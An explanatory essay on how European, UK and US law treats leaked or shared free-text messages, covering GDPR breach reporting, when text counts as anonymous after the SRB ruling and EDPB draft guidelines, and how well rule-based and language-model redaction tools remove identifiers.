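A company can tell within minutes what data a leaked bookings table contains by reading its column headings, but an archive of messages has no such headings. The EDPB asks companies to judge the risk of a breach by the sensitivity of the data, how easily an outsider could identify people, whether children are among them, how severe the consequences would be and how many people are affected. For leaked messages, all of these except the number of people depend on what people wrote.

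Suppose the travel company's provider leaves a backup of 200,000 support messages, from about 85,000 customers, in an open folder:

| Time | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | A security researcher emails the provider ten of the messages, and the provider closes the folder | The provider must tell the company without undue delay |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The provider tells the travel company | The company is aware and its 72 hours begin |
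| Tuesday 18:00 | Access records show that two unknown visitors copied everything | A risk is no longer unlikely |
| Wednesday 12:00 | The company sends the Czech authority a first report, with the two totals and a note that it is still examining the contents | It has met the deadline with 46 hours to spare |
| Wednesday 17:00 | Two employees finish reading a random sample of 400 messages, 12 of which mention someone's health | The risk is probably high, so the company must tell people |
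| Thursday 10:00 | The company emails all 85,000 customers | It has told most of the people affected |
| Friday 10:00 | The 72 hours end while the full search is still running | The remaining details can follow in phases |

Twelve messages in 400 suggest about 6,000 in the whole archive, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3,400 to 10,300. That is precise enough for the authority, which accepts approximate figures, but it doesn't identify the messages. The sample is also likely to miss rarer details. If 200 messages in the archive contain a passport number, a sample of 400 will miss all of them about two times in three.

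The company therefore has to search everything. Suppose it uses a classifier that finds 90% of the health messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its staff then have to read 5,400 real cases and 9,700 false alarms, which takes six people about two working days at 20 seconds per message. The classifier still misses 600 health messages. The search can also add to the risk, because uploading the archive to a new AI service gives another outsider a copy of the leaked text.

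The company in the example emails everyone before the search ends. This seems right because two strangers hold the whole archive, and a fraudster who can quote a genuine booking is convincing. The EDPB does warn that too many notices cause fatigue, and most of these customers probably wrote about invoices and suitcases. After the search, the company can write again to the people whose messages contained a diagnosis or a passport number, with advice specific to that information.

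An email to customers does not reach everyone the messages describe. Jana can tell her family, but the archive also includes a noisy neighbour on a coach tour whom a customer complained about, and the company may have no address for him. Without one, it would have to rely on a public announcement, which he may never see.

### Leaks of text without names

If the provider had replaced all names with customer numbers before making the backup, and the list linking numbers to names was safe, the leak would still be a breach, because pseudonymised data are personal data. The EDPB accepts that pseudonymisation can make people harder to identify, but not that it makes data unintelligible, so the exception for encryption does not apply. For a table of order amounts, the customer numbers might reduce the risk enough that no report is due. But the refund message would still contain the boy's age, town,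 illness and date of treatment, which might identify him.

The company may also have believed that the text was anonymous and that it therefore had no reporting duties. According to paragraph 42 of the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, a security incident can reopen the question of whether data is anonymous, particularly if anonymity depended on keeping other information secret. The organisation that suffered the incident then has to work out its role and whether Articles 33 and 34 apply to it.

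For example, suppose the travel company gives a university messages without names for the university's own research on complaints. Only the company's booking file could reveal who wrote them, and the university has no realistic way of getting it. The text may be anonymous for the university but not for the company, which still has to protect it as personal data. If hackers steal the university's copy and the booking file later appears online, anyone can match dates and destinations to names. The text has then become personal data, and the university may have to report a theft it had treated as harmless. Presumably its 72 hours to report begin when it is reasonably certain of both the theft and the new means of identification.

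The result is different for a labelling firm that receives the same text and works on the company's instructions. The EDPB takes the perspective of the company that hired the firm when assessing whether the firm's data is personal. The firm must therefore tell the company about a leak even if nobody at the firm could have identified a customer.

The EDPB also counts cybercriminals among those who might identify people from data. In one of its examples, a media company shares data that are anonymous for a public authority, because the authority obeys the law and will not break into the company's servers. Hackers might break in, because the servers have outdated protection and similar companies have been hacked. If hackers intercepted the shared data, they could identify the people in them, so the company improves its security before testing the data again.

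In a related UK case, attackers broke into the payment terminals of DSG Retail, the electronics chain behind Currys, in 2017 and 2018 and took details of 5.6 million cards. For most cards, they got only the number and expiry date, not the holder's name. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined DSG £500,000 in 2020, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998, which still applied to the attack (ICO, *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal DSG Retail Ltd ruling*, 2024). A tribunal halved the fine in 2022, and in 2024 a higher tribunal accepted DSG's argument that it had no duty to guard the card numbers against people who could not identify the cardholders.

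The Court of Appeal's *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026) reversed this on 19 February 2026. If the controller can identify the person, it has to protect the data against any unauthorised processing, whether or not the intruder can identify anyone. The court relied partly on the wording of the law and partly on the consequences of the higher tribunal's reading. Under that reading, a company would have no duty to defend such data against ransomware, which harms people even if the attacker doesn't know who they are. The court sent the case back to the first tribunal without deciding whether DSG's security had been inadequate. Mishcon de Reya's *DSG v ICO* described a further appeal to the Supreme Court as quite possible, although DSG had announced none.

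The judgment concerned the duty to protect data under the old Act. The ICO (2026) calls it an important guide to the present rules, and HSF Kramer, in *DSG v ICO*, expects the same reasoning to apply under the UK GDPR. Allnutt and Markaj (2026), in *DSG v ICO*, go further, concluding that companies must report similar incidents whenever the companies themselves can identify the people involved.

The ruling supports the view that a leak of what is personal data in the controller's hands is a breach, which the company must at least record, but not that every such leak must be reported. Whether the company must also tell the regulator depends on the risk, including how easily the intruder could identify people, which is one of the EDPB's criteria. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the lead judgment, warned that it will often be impossible to rule out that someone holds the missing information needed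 to identify a person. Allnutt and Markaj note that he did not say how likely such "jigsaw" identification must be before it counts. Free text usually contains several identifying details already, so a company would need good evidence to call the risk unlikely.

### The proposal to report less

The Commission's Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law, would require companies to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The proposal also includes common templates and lists of high-risk circumstances, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. A bank can currently have to report a single attack separately to several bodies. Under the proposal, reports would go through a single entry point, which would also serve NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and DORA, its digital resilience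 rules for the financial sector, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*.

The case for the change is mostly about workload. DLA Piper's survey counted an average of 443 reported breaches a day across Europe, and many concern a single misdirected letter. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026), a higher threshold would let authorities spend their time on the most serious incidents. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. They expect these changes to cut the burden on organisations significantly "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data". In the same opinion they strongly opposed the Commission's new definition of personal data, so they were not simply deferring to the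 Commission. They want the EDPB alone to prepare and approve the templates and lists, and they stress that the portal must be secure. It would collect descriptions of weaknesses that companies may not yet have fixed.

The main objection is that the change would remove an outside check on the company's judgement. At present, a company that considers a breach risky, but not highly risky, tells the authority but not its customers, and the authority can disagree and order it to tell them. Under the proposal, the same threshold would apply to both duties, so the authority would usually hear only about breaches that the company had judged serious, and a company that underestimated the risk would tell nobody. The EDPB wrote in 2023 that early reports help ensure that decisions about telling people are correct. Companies would presumably still have to record such breaches, but an authority has little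 reason to ask for the records of an incident it has never heard of.

Free text makes this objection stronger, because a company that has not searched its messages can honestly believe that they contain nothing serious. The travel company filed its first report before its employees had finished reading even a small sample. Under a high-risk threshold, it could have waited until they finished, and a less careful company could have skipped the sample and reported nothing. The lists of high-risk circumstances might prevent this if they treated any large collection of private messages as high-risk until the company had searched it.

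The longer deadline matters less because companies can already report in phases, so they do not need a fourth day to finish their investigation. It would mainly help small firms without weekend staff, which would have until Tuesday instead of Monday to report a breach they discovered on a Friday morning.

### The American rule for health records

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 33. For health information, the main federal rule comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. They must tell patients about a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. If it affects 500 people or more, they must tell the federal health department within the same period. They can report smaller breaches once a year.

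The regulator therefore often learns of a breach much later than in Europe, but patients may hear about more breaches. HIPAA requires an organisation to tell patients unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised, whereas the GDPR requires this only when the risk to them is high. A hospital in Ohio that posts one discharge letter to the wrong address may have to tell the patient, while a hospital in Austria may only have to record the mistake. HIPAA's duty to tell patients, like the GDPR's, does not cover properly encrypted data if the key is safe.

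For text, the larger difference is in what the rules cover. Under HIPAA, a hospital can treat notes as de-identified once it has removed 18 listed kinds of identifier, provided it does not actually know that the remaining text could identify a patient. It does not have to report a leak of those notes. HIPAA would not apply to the travel company, because the company provides no healthcare. Jana's message would fall under state breach laws. Many of these cover a name only when it appears with listed details such as a social security or bank card number, and only some list medical information.

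## When text counts as anonymous in law

No article of the GDPR defines anonymous data. The test is in Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. A person is identifiable if the controller "or another person" could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", which include singling them out. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology. If nobody could identify a person by such means, the information is anonymous.

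The wording does not specify who the other person is. When the travel company sends a university messages without names, the university holds personal data if the other person can be anyone, including the company with its booking file. But if the other person can only be someone whose knowledge the university could realistically obtain, the messages may be anonymous for the university. European lawyers argued over these two readings for more than a decade.

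### From the 2014 opinion to *Breyer*

In April 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators later replaced by the EDPB, published an opinion on anonymisation under the 1995 directive, which had a similar recital. The regulators asked whether anyone could still single out a person in the data, link records about them, or infer something about them. The lawyers van Quathem and Cooper took the opinion to mean that data stay personal as long as any party, not necessarily the recipient, can connect them to a living person. The regulators wrote that a company that strips identifiers from a dataset but keeps the original is still sharing personal data. On this strict reading, hardly any company could share anonymous text without first destroying its own records.

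Two years later, both sides found support in the CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer, a German politician, had sued to stop federal websites from storing his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. His address changed from time to time, and only his access provider knew which customer had it at a given time. The court held that the address was personal data for the website operator if the operator had legal means of getting the provider's information. German law seemed to offer such means, because after a cyberattack the operator could turn to the authorities, who could obtain the name.

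Supporters of the strict reading pointed out that someone else held the identifying information. Their opponents replied that the court had asked what the operator itself could do, and had excluded means that are illegal or take disproportionate effort.

### The Banco Popular comments

The next big case was about free text. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote off the shares of Spain's Banco Popular and sold the bank. It later asked the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. They had to prove who they were before typing their comments into an online form with seven questions.

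The agency received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 it sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Only the agency could connect a code to a name. Five people complained to the EDPS that the agency's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled his decision in 2023, and he appealed. The agency fell under the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions, which the CJEU interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

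The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *SRB*, rejected the strict reading. The court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which had the names. They could be anonymous for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could not undo the coding or identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It held that the relevant perspective for assessing identifiability depends on the circumstances, so PPC Land (2026) overstates the ruling when it reports that the recipient's perspective must be used.

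The agency still lost on the privacy notice. When a controller collects personal data, it has to tell people who will receive the data, partly so that they can refuse to provide it. The agency knew who everyone was when it collected the comments, so it had to mention Deloitte, even if the comments later became anonymous to Deloitte. Likewise, the travel company has to mention universities in its privacy notice if it plans to send them messages, however thoroughly it removes identifying details first.

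The General Court had criticised the EDPS for not examining the content, purpose and effect of each comment before deciding that it related to a person. The CJEU also held that this examination was unnecessary, because a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to whoever holds it. Most complaints, reviews and chat messages therefore relate to their writers, and whether they count as anonymous depends only on whether anyone can identify the writers.

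The cross-checking condition is also harder to meet for text than for a table. If a shareholder had mentioned that she was the widow of a particular branch manager, the 33-digit code would not have hidden her identity.

### Whose perspective, and what they could do

The EDPB turned the ruling into a method in its draft Guidelines 02/2026, which update the 2014 opinion. It took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. Its guidelines on fines took a year to go from draft to final, so the anonymisation guidelines may not be final before the middle of 2027.

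Under the draft, information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person or if nobody relevant can identify that person. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. For example, if only one person in a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them.

Whose ability to identify people matters depends on whom the data are meant to be anonymous for. An independent recipient, such as the university, is judged by what it could do itself, unlike a processor such as the labelling firm. A public text has to be anonymous for all its likely readers. In a 2024 case about a press release that did not name its subject, the CJEU took into account that investigative journalists would read it. If a holder is likely to pass the data on and cannot rule out that the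 next recipient could identify people, the data are personal for both of them.

For text to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone from it must be insignificant, though it need not be zero. This includes identification by methods that the holder would have to hire a specialist to use. The EDPB assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence that a legal ban is not working, for example because nobody enforces it or people have broken it in similar situations.

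A contract is weaker than a law because the parties can change or ignore it. A university's signed promise not to identify anyone can therefore support technical safeguards but cannot replace them.

The board seems to have given contracts more weight in a case about search queries, which are also free text. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has to share anonymised data on queries and clicks with rival search engines. In May 2026 the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (2026), sent the Commission comments on its planned conditions for this sharing. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, even for click data that it called highly unique.

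The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Talus warned that the comments were "highly contextual" and might not be enough in other cases. The Commission can impose the conditions on Alphabet by a binding decision and monitor them, but nobody does either for a contract between a travel company and a university. Talus also pointed out that the anonymisation concerned only the person who typed the query. The GDPR still protects anyone mentioned in it, so if Jana Nováková had searched for her son's hospital, removing her identity would not have been enough to protect her son's identity.

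The EDPB advises against relying on the argument, sometimes made by developers, that nobody would bother to identify the people in their text. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification also happens by accident, as when a student labelling messages recognises a neighbour. But the EDPB allows an assessor to weigh what the identified data would be worth to someone against the effort and the risk, so part of the developers' argument can still count.

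An assessor can use either of two approaches to decide whether data are anonymous. The contextual approach considers what each relevant party could realistically do to identify someone. It follows the law most closely, but the assessor may overlook a party and wrongly call the data anonymous. The simplified approach ignores the differences between parties and assumes that if a method of identification exists, someone can use it, so it may treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and switching to the contextual one if the data fail. Text with any personal detail will usually fail the simplified approach because the writer's friends could recognise it, so most decisions about text will depend on the contextual one.

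### The three criteria

Under either approach, the assessor tests the data against three criteria, which revise those of 2014. The law firm William Fry summarises them much as in this table, and the examples are the EDPB's:

| Criterion | Data pass if | Example of data that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no combination of details is unique to one person | five patient records with sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis, all of them different |
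| No Linkage | nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person elsewhere | a board-game shop's purchase records, which match lists on a public website where people log the games they own |
| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from them | pay totals showing that six engineers earn €550,000 and five of them €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000 |

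A record is everything in the data known to relate to one person, so ten messages with the same customer number form a single record. Longer records are more likely to be unique. Deleting the customer numbers therefore helps even if the list that links them to names is safe.

The No Inference criterion rules out conclusions that are both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests and it depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. One might guess from "green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green, but the guess comes from a fact about people in general, so the sentence is still anonymous. A bank that learns from old loans that a certain kind of customer often defaults can apply this to a new applicant without making the old loan data personal.

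For harder cases, the EDPB proposes applying the same anonymisation process A to the original dataset D and to D′, a copy without the records of a man named John Smith. The results, A(D) and A(D′), are then compared. A conclusion about Smith depends on his data if it follows only from A(D), but not if it follows equally well from A(D′). Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a program's output, is based on the same comparison.

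A conclusion about a person does not have to be certain to identify them, but someone must be confident enough in it to act on it. If a method guesses every employee's salary and gets one right, but nobody can tell which, it has not identified anyone. Text offers less of this protection, because agreement on several details at once tends to show that a match is correct.

If the data pass all three criteria, the holder can safely treat them as anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the holder has to look further:

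- After a failure of No Record Isolation, the question is whether the unique record allows anyone to single out a person. In an example that PPC Land describes, a cinema asks its customers thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects it to a particular customer, so the survey can still be anonymous.
- After a failure of No Linkage, the holder tests the combined information against the three criteria again. If it leads directly to a person, the data are personal, at least for anyone who could make the link.
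- No Inference is harder to get around, because a specific conclusion is by definition about an identifiable person. The contextual approach can still help. If the number of engineers in each team appears only in an internal report, the pay totals fail only for people who can get the report.

### The refund message without its name

With the name removed, the example message reads:

> Refund for [name], please. Our son, 9, started chemotherapy in Brno on 3 May and the school choir trip is off.

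For the travel company, the message fails every test. No other message in the archive is likely to combine a nine-year-old, Brno, 3 May and a choir trip, so the record is unique. The company can also link the message to a named customer by searching its booking file for choir trips refunded in May. It can then infer that this customer's son has cancer, which it could not learn from the booking file alone.

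Deleting the original message would not change this, because tax law obliges the company to keep the booking and refund records. A company can therefore hardly ever make a detailed refund message anonymous for itself. It could replace the message with "a child is ill and the family cancels a trip", which probably fits hundreds of its customers.

The result is less clear for an outside researcher who receives the message for an independent study of complaints. The message is still unique, so the researcher has to ask whether the details single out the boy. The comparison with the cinema survey does little to show that the message is anonymous, because opinions about a cinema probably exist only in the survey, while other people know the boy's age, town and illness and may have published them.

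Whether the researcher can link the message to the boy depends on what is online. Families of children with cancer sometimes raise money on public pages, which may give a first name, an age, a town and a rough date of diagnosis. If the boy's family has such a page, the researcher can identify him from the message. If there is no such page, and no mention in a school newsletter or local paper, only the hospital and the travel company hold matching records. The researcher has no lawful access to those records, so the message passes the No Linkage test.

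No Inference then matters mainly for people who already know the family. A research assistant whose daughter sings in the same choir would recognise the boy and might learn his diagnosis from the message. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a well-protected table of patients and disregards people who know them, because it concludes that the data are extremely unlikely to reach such people even after a leak. A university in Porto could reach the same conclusion about the refund messages, but one in Brno could not be as confident.

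The message is therefore probably anonymous for a distant researcher who has searched and found nothing, but probably not for a researcher in Brno. Removing the town and the date would resolve most of the doubt and take little away from a study of complaints.

A dataset is harder to assess than a single message. Under paragraph 36 of the draft, it is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If some records are identifiable and the holder does not treat them separately, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset. The EDPB compares this to the Meta ruling on blocks of data that include a sensitive item.

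For a large archive, this may be the hardest condition to meet. If reviewers read 400 random messages out of 200,000 and cannot identify anybody, the archive may still contain as many as 1,500 identifiable messages, at 95% confidence. The researcher could treat the rest as anonymous only after finding these messages and setting them aside.

Removing identifiers is itself processing of personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for it, and an Article 9 exception if the text contains health details. The EDPB presumes that the original basis and exception still apply if the removal is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. This would cover a company that removes identifiers from old refund messages to avoid keeping personal data longer than necessary, but not obviously one that does so to train a chatbot. The company must also tell its customers that it will anonymise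 their data and keep a record of how it tested the result. It must not call text "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in it remain identifiable.

### AI agents and old datasets

The effort needed to identify people used to be a good argument for treating text as anonymous. If a person needed 20 minutes to search the web for clues about each message, checking 200,000 messages would take nearly 40 years of full-time work. If an AI agent could do each search for €0.10, checking them all would cost €20,000.

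The EDPB considers that time and cost no longer generally rule out the known methods of re-identification, and it expects AI agents to reduce both further. Agents can also collect and combine public information from many sites, so people like Jana's son are no longer protected by its being scattered. The main remaining obstacle is that some of the information needed, such as the booking file, is not public. For text, this makes it more important to control access to private records and less important how obscure the public clues are.

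The status of a dataset can therefore change even without a leak, and the holder is then accountable for processing personal data. PPC Land writes that a controller whose anonymisation fails becomes accountable for the whole period in which it treated the data as anonymous. This is right if the data were never anonymous, but the draft contains no such statement about data that were anonymous at first and became identifiable later.

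The EDPB recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. It does not expect holders to repeat assessments made under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines, but considers doing so good practice. Reassessment works for the university, which can delete its copy or restrict access to it. It helps much less with published text, because copies may be anywhere by the time the risk grows.

### Does the relative test create a loophole?

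The law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) says the draft provides "welcome clarity". The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* also approves of the contextual test, because a unique record is no longer automatically personal data. The CJEU's practical reason for a test that depends on the holder was that someone who cannot find out who the people are cannot fulfil some duties, such as the duty to inform them. The test also rewards companies that remove identifiers before sharing text. Under the strict reading, the university would have had much the same duties whether or not the names were there.

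Critics fear that data will fall outside the law when they are passed to someone else. The EDPS (2025) argued in court that the Banco Popular comments were personal data because the agency could identify their authors, even if Deloitte could not. The EDPB supported the EDPS and warned that recipients could otherwise share, publish or export pseudonymised data without GDPR restrictions.

The CJEU answered that the data are personal for any later transfer if the new recipient might be able to identify people. This meets the objection in principle, but it works only if the holder realises the data are personal. A university that wrongly believes its text is anonymous keeps no record of processing, tells nobody when it passes the text on, and does not report a leak. A regulator would probably learn of the mistake only after somebody had been identified.

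Participants at a stakeholder event also disagreed about singling out, according to the EDPB (2026). Some asked the EDPB to reconsider this criterion. Others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because companies can use them to act on individuals, for instance by choosing which adverts they see. The draft follows the second view and treats people as identifiable if someone can distinguish them and treat them differently.

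The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would write the relative test into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, and it would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient has such means. The EDPB and the EDPS object that this goes further than codifying *SRB*. National Law Review traces their objection to paragraphs 84 and 85 of the judgment, which deal with onward transfers.

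The difference would matter if the university sold its messages to a data broker that could match them to names. Under *SRB*, the university would be transferring personal data and would need a legal basis for the sale, whereas under the Commission's text only the broker would be handling personal data. The objection seems right here, because the university could most easily prevent the harm.

The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council's text keeps the current definition and instead clarifies the rules on pseudonymisation. Svenskt Näringsliv called this a step in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. If the Parliament agrees with the Council, *SRB* and the EDPB's guidelines will continue to determine what counts as anonymous.

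### The American list and the British intruder

American health law has a simpler method. HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule lists 18 identifiers to remove, covering details of patients and their relatives, employers and household members. They include names, places smaller than a state (with an exception for the first digits of some postcodes), all parts of a date except the year, ages over 89, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. A hospital can instead have an expert determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small.

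If an American hospital held a Czech family's refund message, it would remove the name, "Brno" and "3 May". It could keep the boy's age, the chemotherapy and the choir trip. Czechia has perhaps 110,000 nine-year-olds. About 16 of them develop cancer each year, and few of those can have had a choir trip booked. Anyone who knew the family could still recognise the boy, but a stranger would have little information to identify him by.

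A hospital can check its work against a list, and a developer can measure how many of the listed items a tool finds. But people can be identified in ways that nobody thought to list. A note about "the mayor's youngest, after the fire at the bakery" contains no name, date or place name. Whether the catch-all item covers such a phrase depends on how it is interpreted, and software that looks for names and numbers will probably miss the phrase. The EDPB's criteria would cover it, but a developer cannot use them to determine in advance which words to delete.

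Under Californian privacy law, data counts as de-identified only if the business takes reasonable measures to keep it from being linked to a person, publicly commits not to re-identify anyone, and binds recipients by contract to do the same. The EDPB, by contrast, treats a contract only as support for technical measures. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) compares the American and European rules and describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, which helps explain why the same text can be regulated in one place and free to use in another.

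The United Kingdom has the same Recital 26 as the EU, but its regulator, the ICO, recommends a more practical test. A company imagines a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data but has no prior knowledge. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people questions, but is not a specialist hacker and does not commit burglary. If the intruder would probably succeed, the data are not anonymous.

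The test avoids arguments about motive because it assumes one. It also suits text, since a company can give a few colleagues a sample of messages and see whom they can identify. For the refund message, an intruder could search fundraising pages, then phone school choirs in Brno and ask whose trip was cancelled. That might well work, so the message would probably fail the test as long as it named the town.

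The British test is narrower than the EDPB's in one respect. It assumes an intruder who obeys the law and so would not steal the travel company's booking file, whereas the EDPB's test can include cybercriminals. Relying on this intruder alone would also be a mistake, because someone with no prior knowledge is less likely to recognise the boy than his choir teacher is.

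## How identifiers are removed from text and how well it works

Under any of these tests, a company that wants anonymous text first has to find the identifying details in it. *Why is anonymising text so difficult?*, a guide from the Norwegian welfare administration (NAV), describes the usual process as a loop. Software detects and masks personal details, and then somebody assesses how much risk and useful content remain. The text goes back for more editing until both are acceptable.

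### The refund message in a pipeline

Most tools start with pattern rules, which describe the shape of an identifier. A rule that looks for a number followed by the name of a month finds "3 May", and others find email addresses, phone numbers and bank card numbers. Rules seldom remove anything by mistake, but names have no fixed shape, so "Jana Nováková" and "Brno" stay in the message. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested rules alone on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. The rules found 57% of the identifiers, and 96% of what they removed was a real identifier. Nearly three-quarters of the identifiers were dates, which suit rules well, so rules would probably find a smaller share in most other text.

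A list of names to delete would not solve this. NAV points out that many Norwegian first names, such as Dag and Liv, are also common nouns. Deleting every "dag" would also remove the word for "day".

The next step is therefore a trained name detector, a model trained on texts in which people have marked the names. It uses the surrounding words to decide whether something is a name. It would probably find both Jana Nováková and Brno, but it would leave "9", "our son" and "the school choir trip", because these are not names. It can also miss names that only insiders recognise. At the Texas hospital, every tool that Palacios and colleagues tested had trouble with identifiers such as "TCH", the hospital's abbreviation, and the names of its buildings. The travel company's equivalent might be a trip code that only one school group had.

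The company then has to decide what to put in place of the details:

| Method | The refund message afterwards |
|---|---|
| Masking | Refund for [person 1], please. Our son, 9, started chemotherapy in [place 1] on [date 1] and the school choir trip is off. |
| Generalising | Refund for a customer, please. Our son, of primary school age, started chemotherapy in Czechia in the spring and a school trip is off. |
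| Substituting | Refund for Petra Dvořáková, please. Our son, 9, started chemotherapy in Olomouc on 12 May and the school choir trip is off. |

Masking shows where text has been removed, but anything the detector missed is easy to spot. In this example, masking leaves the boy's age, his illness and the choir trip.

Of the three, only generalising changed the age and the choir, and it did so because a person chose the wording. This is harder to automate. *Current State in Privacy-Preserving Text Preprocessing for Domain-Agnostic NLP* (Sinha, Saha and Saha, 2025) describes systems that look up broader terms in Wikidata, a public database of facts, until each term could refer to at least a set number of people or things. These systems tend to remove too much.

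Unlike the other two methods, substitution hides any real name the software misses, because readers cannot tell it from the invented ones around it. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, a study of reports on the side effects of medicines, recommends a plain label for readability and mentions invented names as extra protection. But substitution also puts false statements in the text, so a researcher who counted complaints by town would put Jana's in Olomouc.

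Substitution also goes wrong when the software treats each document separately. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows a note in which "Jon Smith" became "Morgan Blake" while "J Smith", the same doctor, became "B Cooper". The patient's new birth date made him 43, yet the text still mentioned his 50th birthday. The paper's system keeps a map of all the people, places and dates in a patient's records, and moves all the patient's dates by the same amount. The share of names and other details that stayed consistent rose from 62.1% to 92.5%, and the share of dates from 46% to 91.9%.

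Replacing a person's name with the same false name every time creates a risk that these scores don't measure. If Jana writes five times and her name is changed to Petra Dvořáková in every message, anyone can combine the five into one longer and more identifiable record. Inconsistent replacements are better for a researcher who only wants to know why people ask for refunds.

### Rewriting with a language model

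A large language model can detect the identifiers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) presents an open-source tool for hospital notes in which a model lists the identifying passages and ordinary software removes them. The software ignores any listed passage that does not occur in the original, so the model cannot add text to the note. The tool runs on a single graphics card inside the hospital, so no outside provider receives the notes.

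On the notes Burkin used for development, the language model alone found 95.6% of the identifiers, and a trained clinical detector alone found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, mainly because the detector recognised 19 of the 23 place names the model had missed. But only 57% of the combination's removals were correct, against 88% for the model alone. When Burkin asked the model to check its own list, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

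Other tools have a model rewrite the text. In the most elaborate version, one model acts as an attacker and guesses what it can about the person, then a second model edits the text to prevent those guesses, and they repeat this several times. For the refund message, the attacker might guess that the writer has a son of about nine in Brno who has cancer and sings in a choir. After a few rounds the text might read "a customer asks for a refund because a child in the family is ill", which a name detector would not have produced.

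Rewriting introduces a new kind of error, because the model can invent details. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine systems on 3,650 records from hospitals in Oxford. One small model, Gemma 7B, added an injury that the patient never had and recommended treatments. The researchers noticed no invented details from the larger models. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. A simple check of how much the text has changed helps. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes bc2, a tool that removes names and signs of race from police reports for prosecutors in California. The tool rejects its output and tries again if more than a tenth of the characters outside the removed passages have changed.

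### Recall, precision and 20,000 leaks

Recall is the share of the identifiers in a text that a tool finds. When it is low, identifiers that could expose people stay in the text. Precision is the share of the removed passages that were identifiers. When it is low, the tool also removes a lot of text that should have stayed. Suppose some messages contain 2,000 identifiers, and a tool removes 2,100 passages, of which 1,900 are identifiers. Its recall is 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%, and its precision is 1,900 out of 2,100, or about 90%.

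A single recall figure for all identifiers can hide failures on particular types. Of the 6,901 words in the Oxford records that were names, only 31 were patients' names and the rest were staff names. A tool could miss every patient's name and still have a recall above 99% on names. One of the tools that Kuo and colleagues tested found 98% of names but only 24% of phone numbers, because it did not recognise the format of the hospital's internal extensions. Further training on local records raised its recall on phone numbers to 99% but lowered its recall on names to 79%.

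Recall per identifier also says little about how many people are exposed. Take a million medical notes with two direct identifiers each, and a tool with 99% recall:

- The notes contain 2 million identifiers, and the tool misses 1% of them, or 20,000.
- If the notes come from a million different patients and the misses are spread at random, about 19,900 patients have at least one identifier left in their note.
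- If they come from 100,000 patients with ten notes each, every patient has 20 identifiers, and the chance that the tool finds all of them is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82%. About 18,000 patients, nearly one in five, are exposed somewhere.

In practice, misses cluster because a tool that does not recognise an unusual surname will miss it every time. Fewer people are then exposed, but each of them is exposed more often. At 99.9% recall the total falls to 2,000, but none of the tools Burkin tested reached that level.

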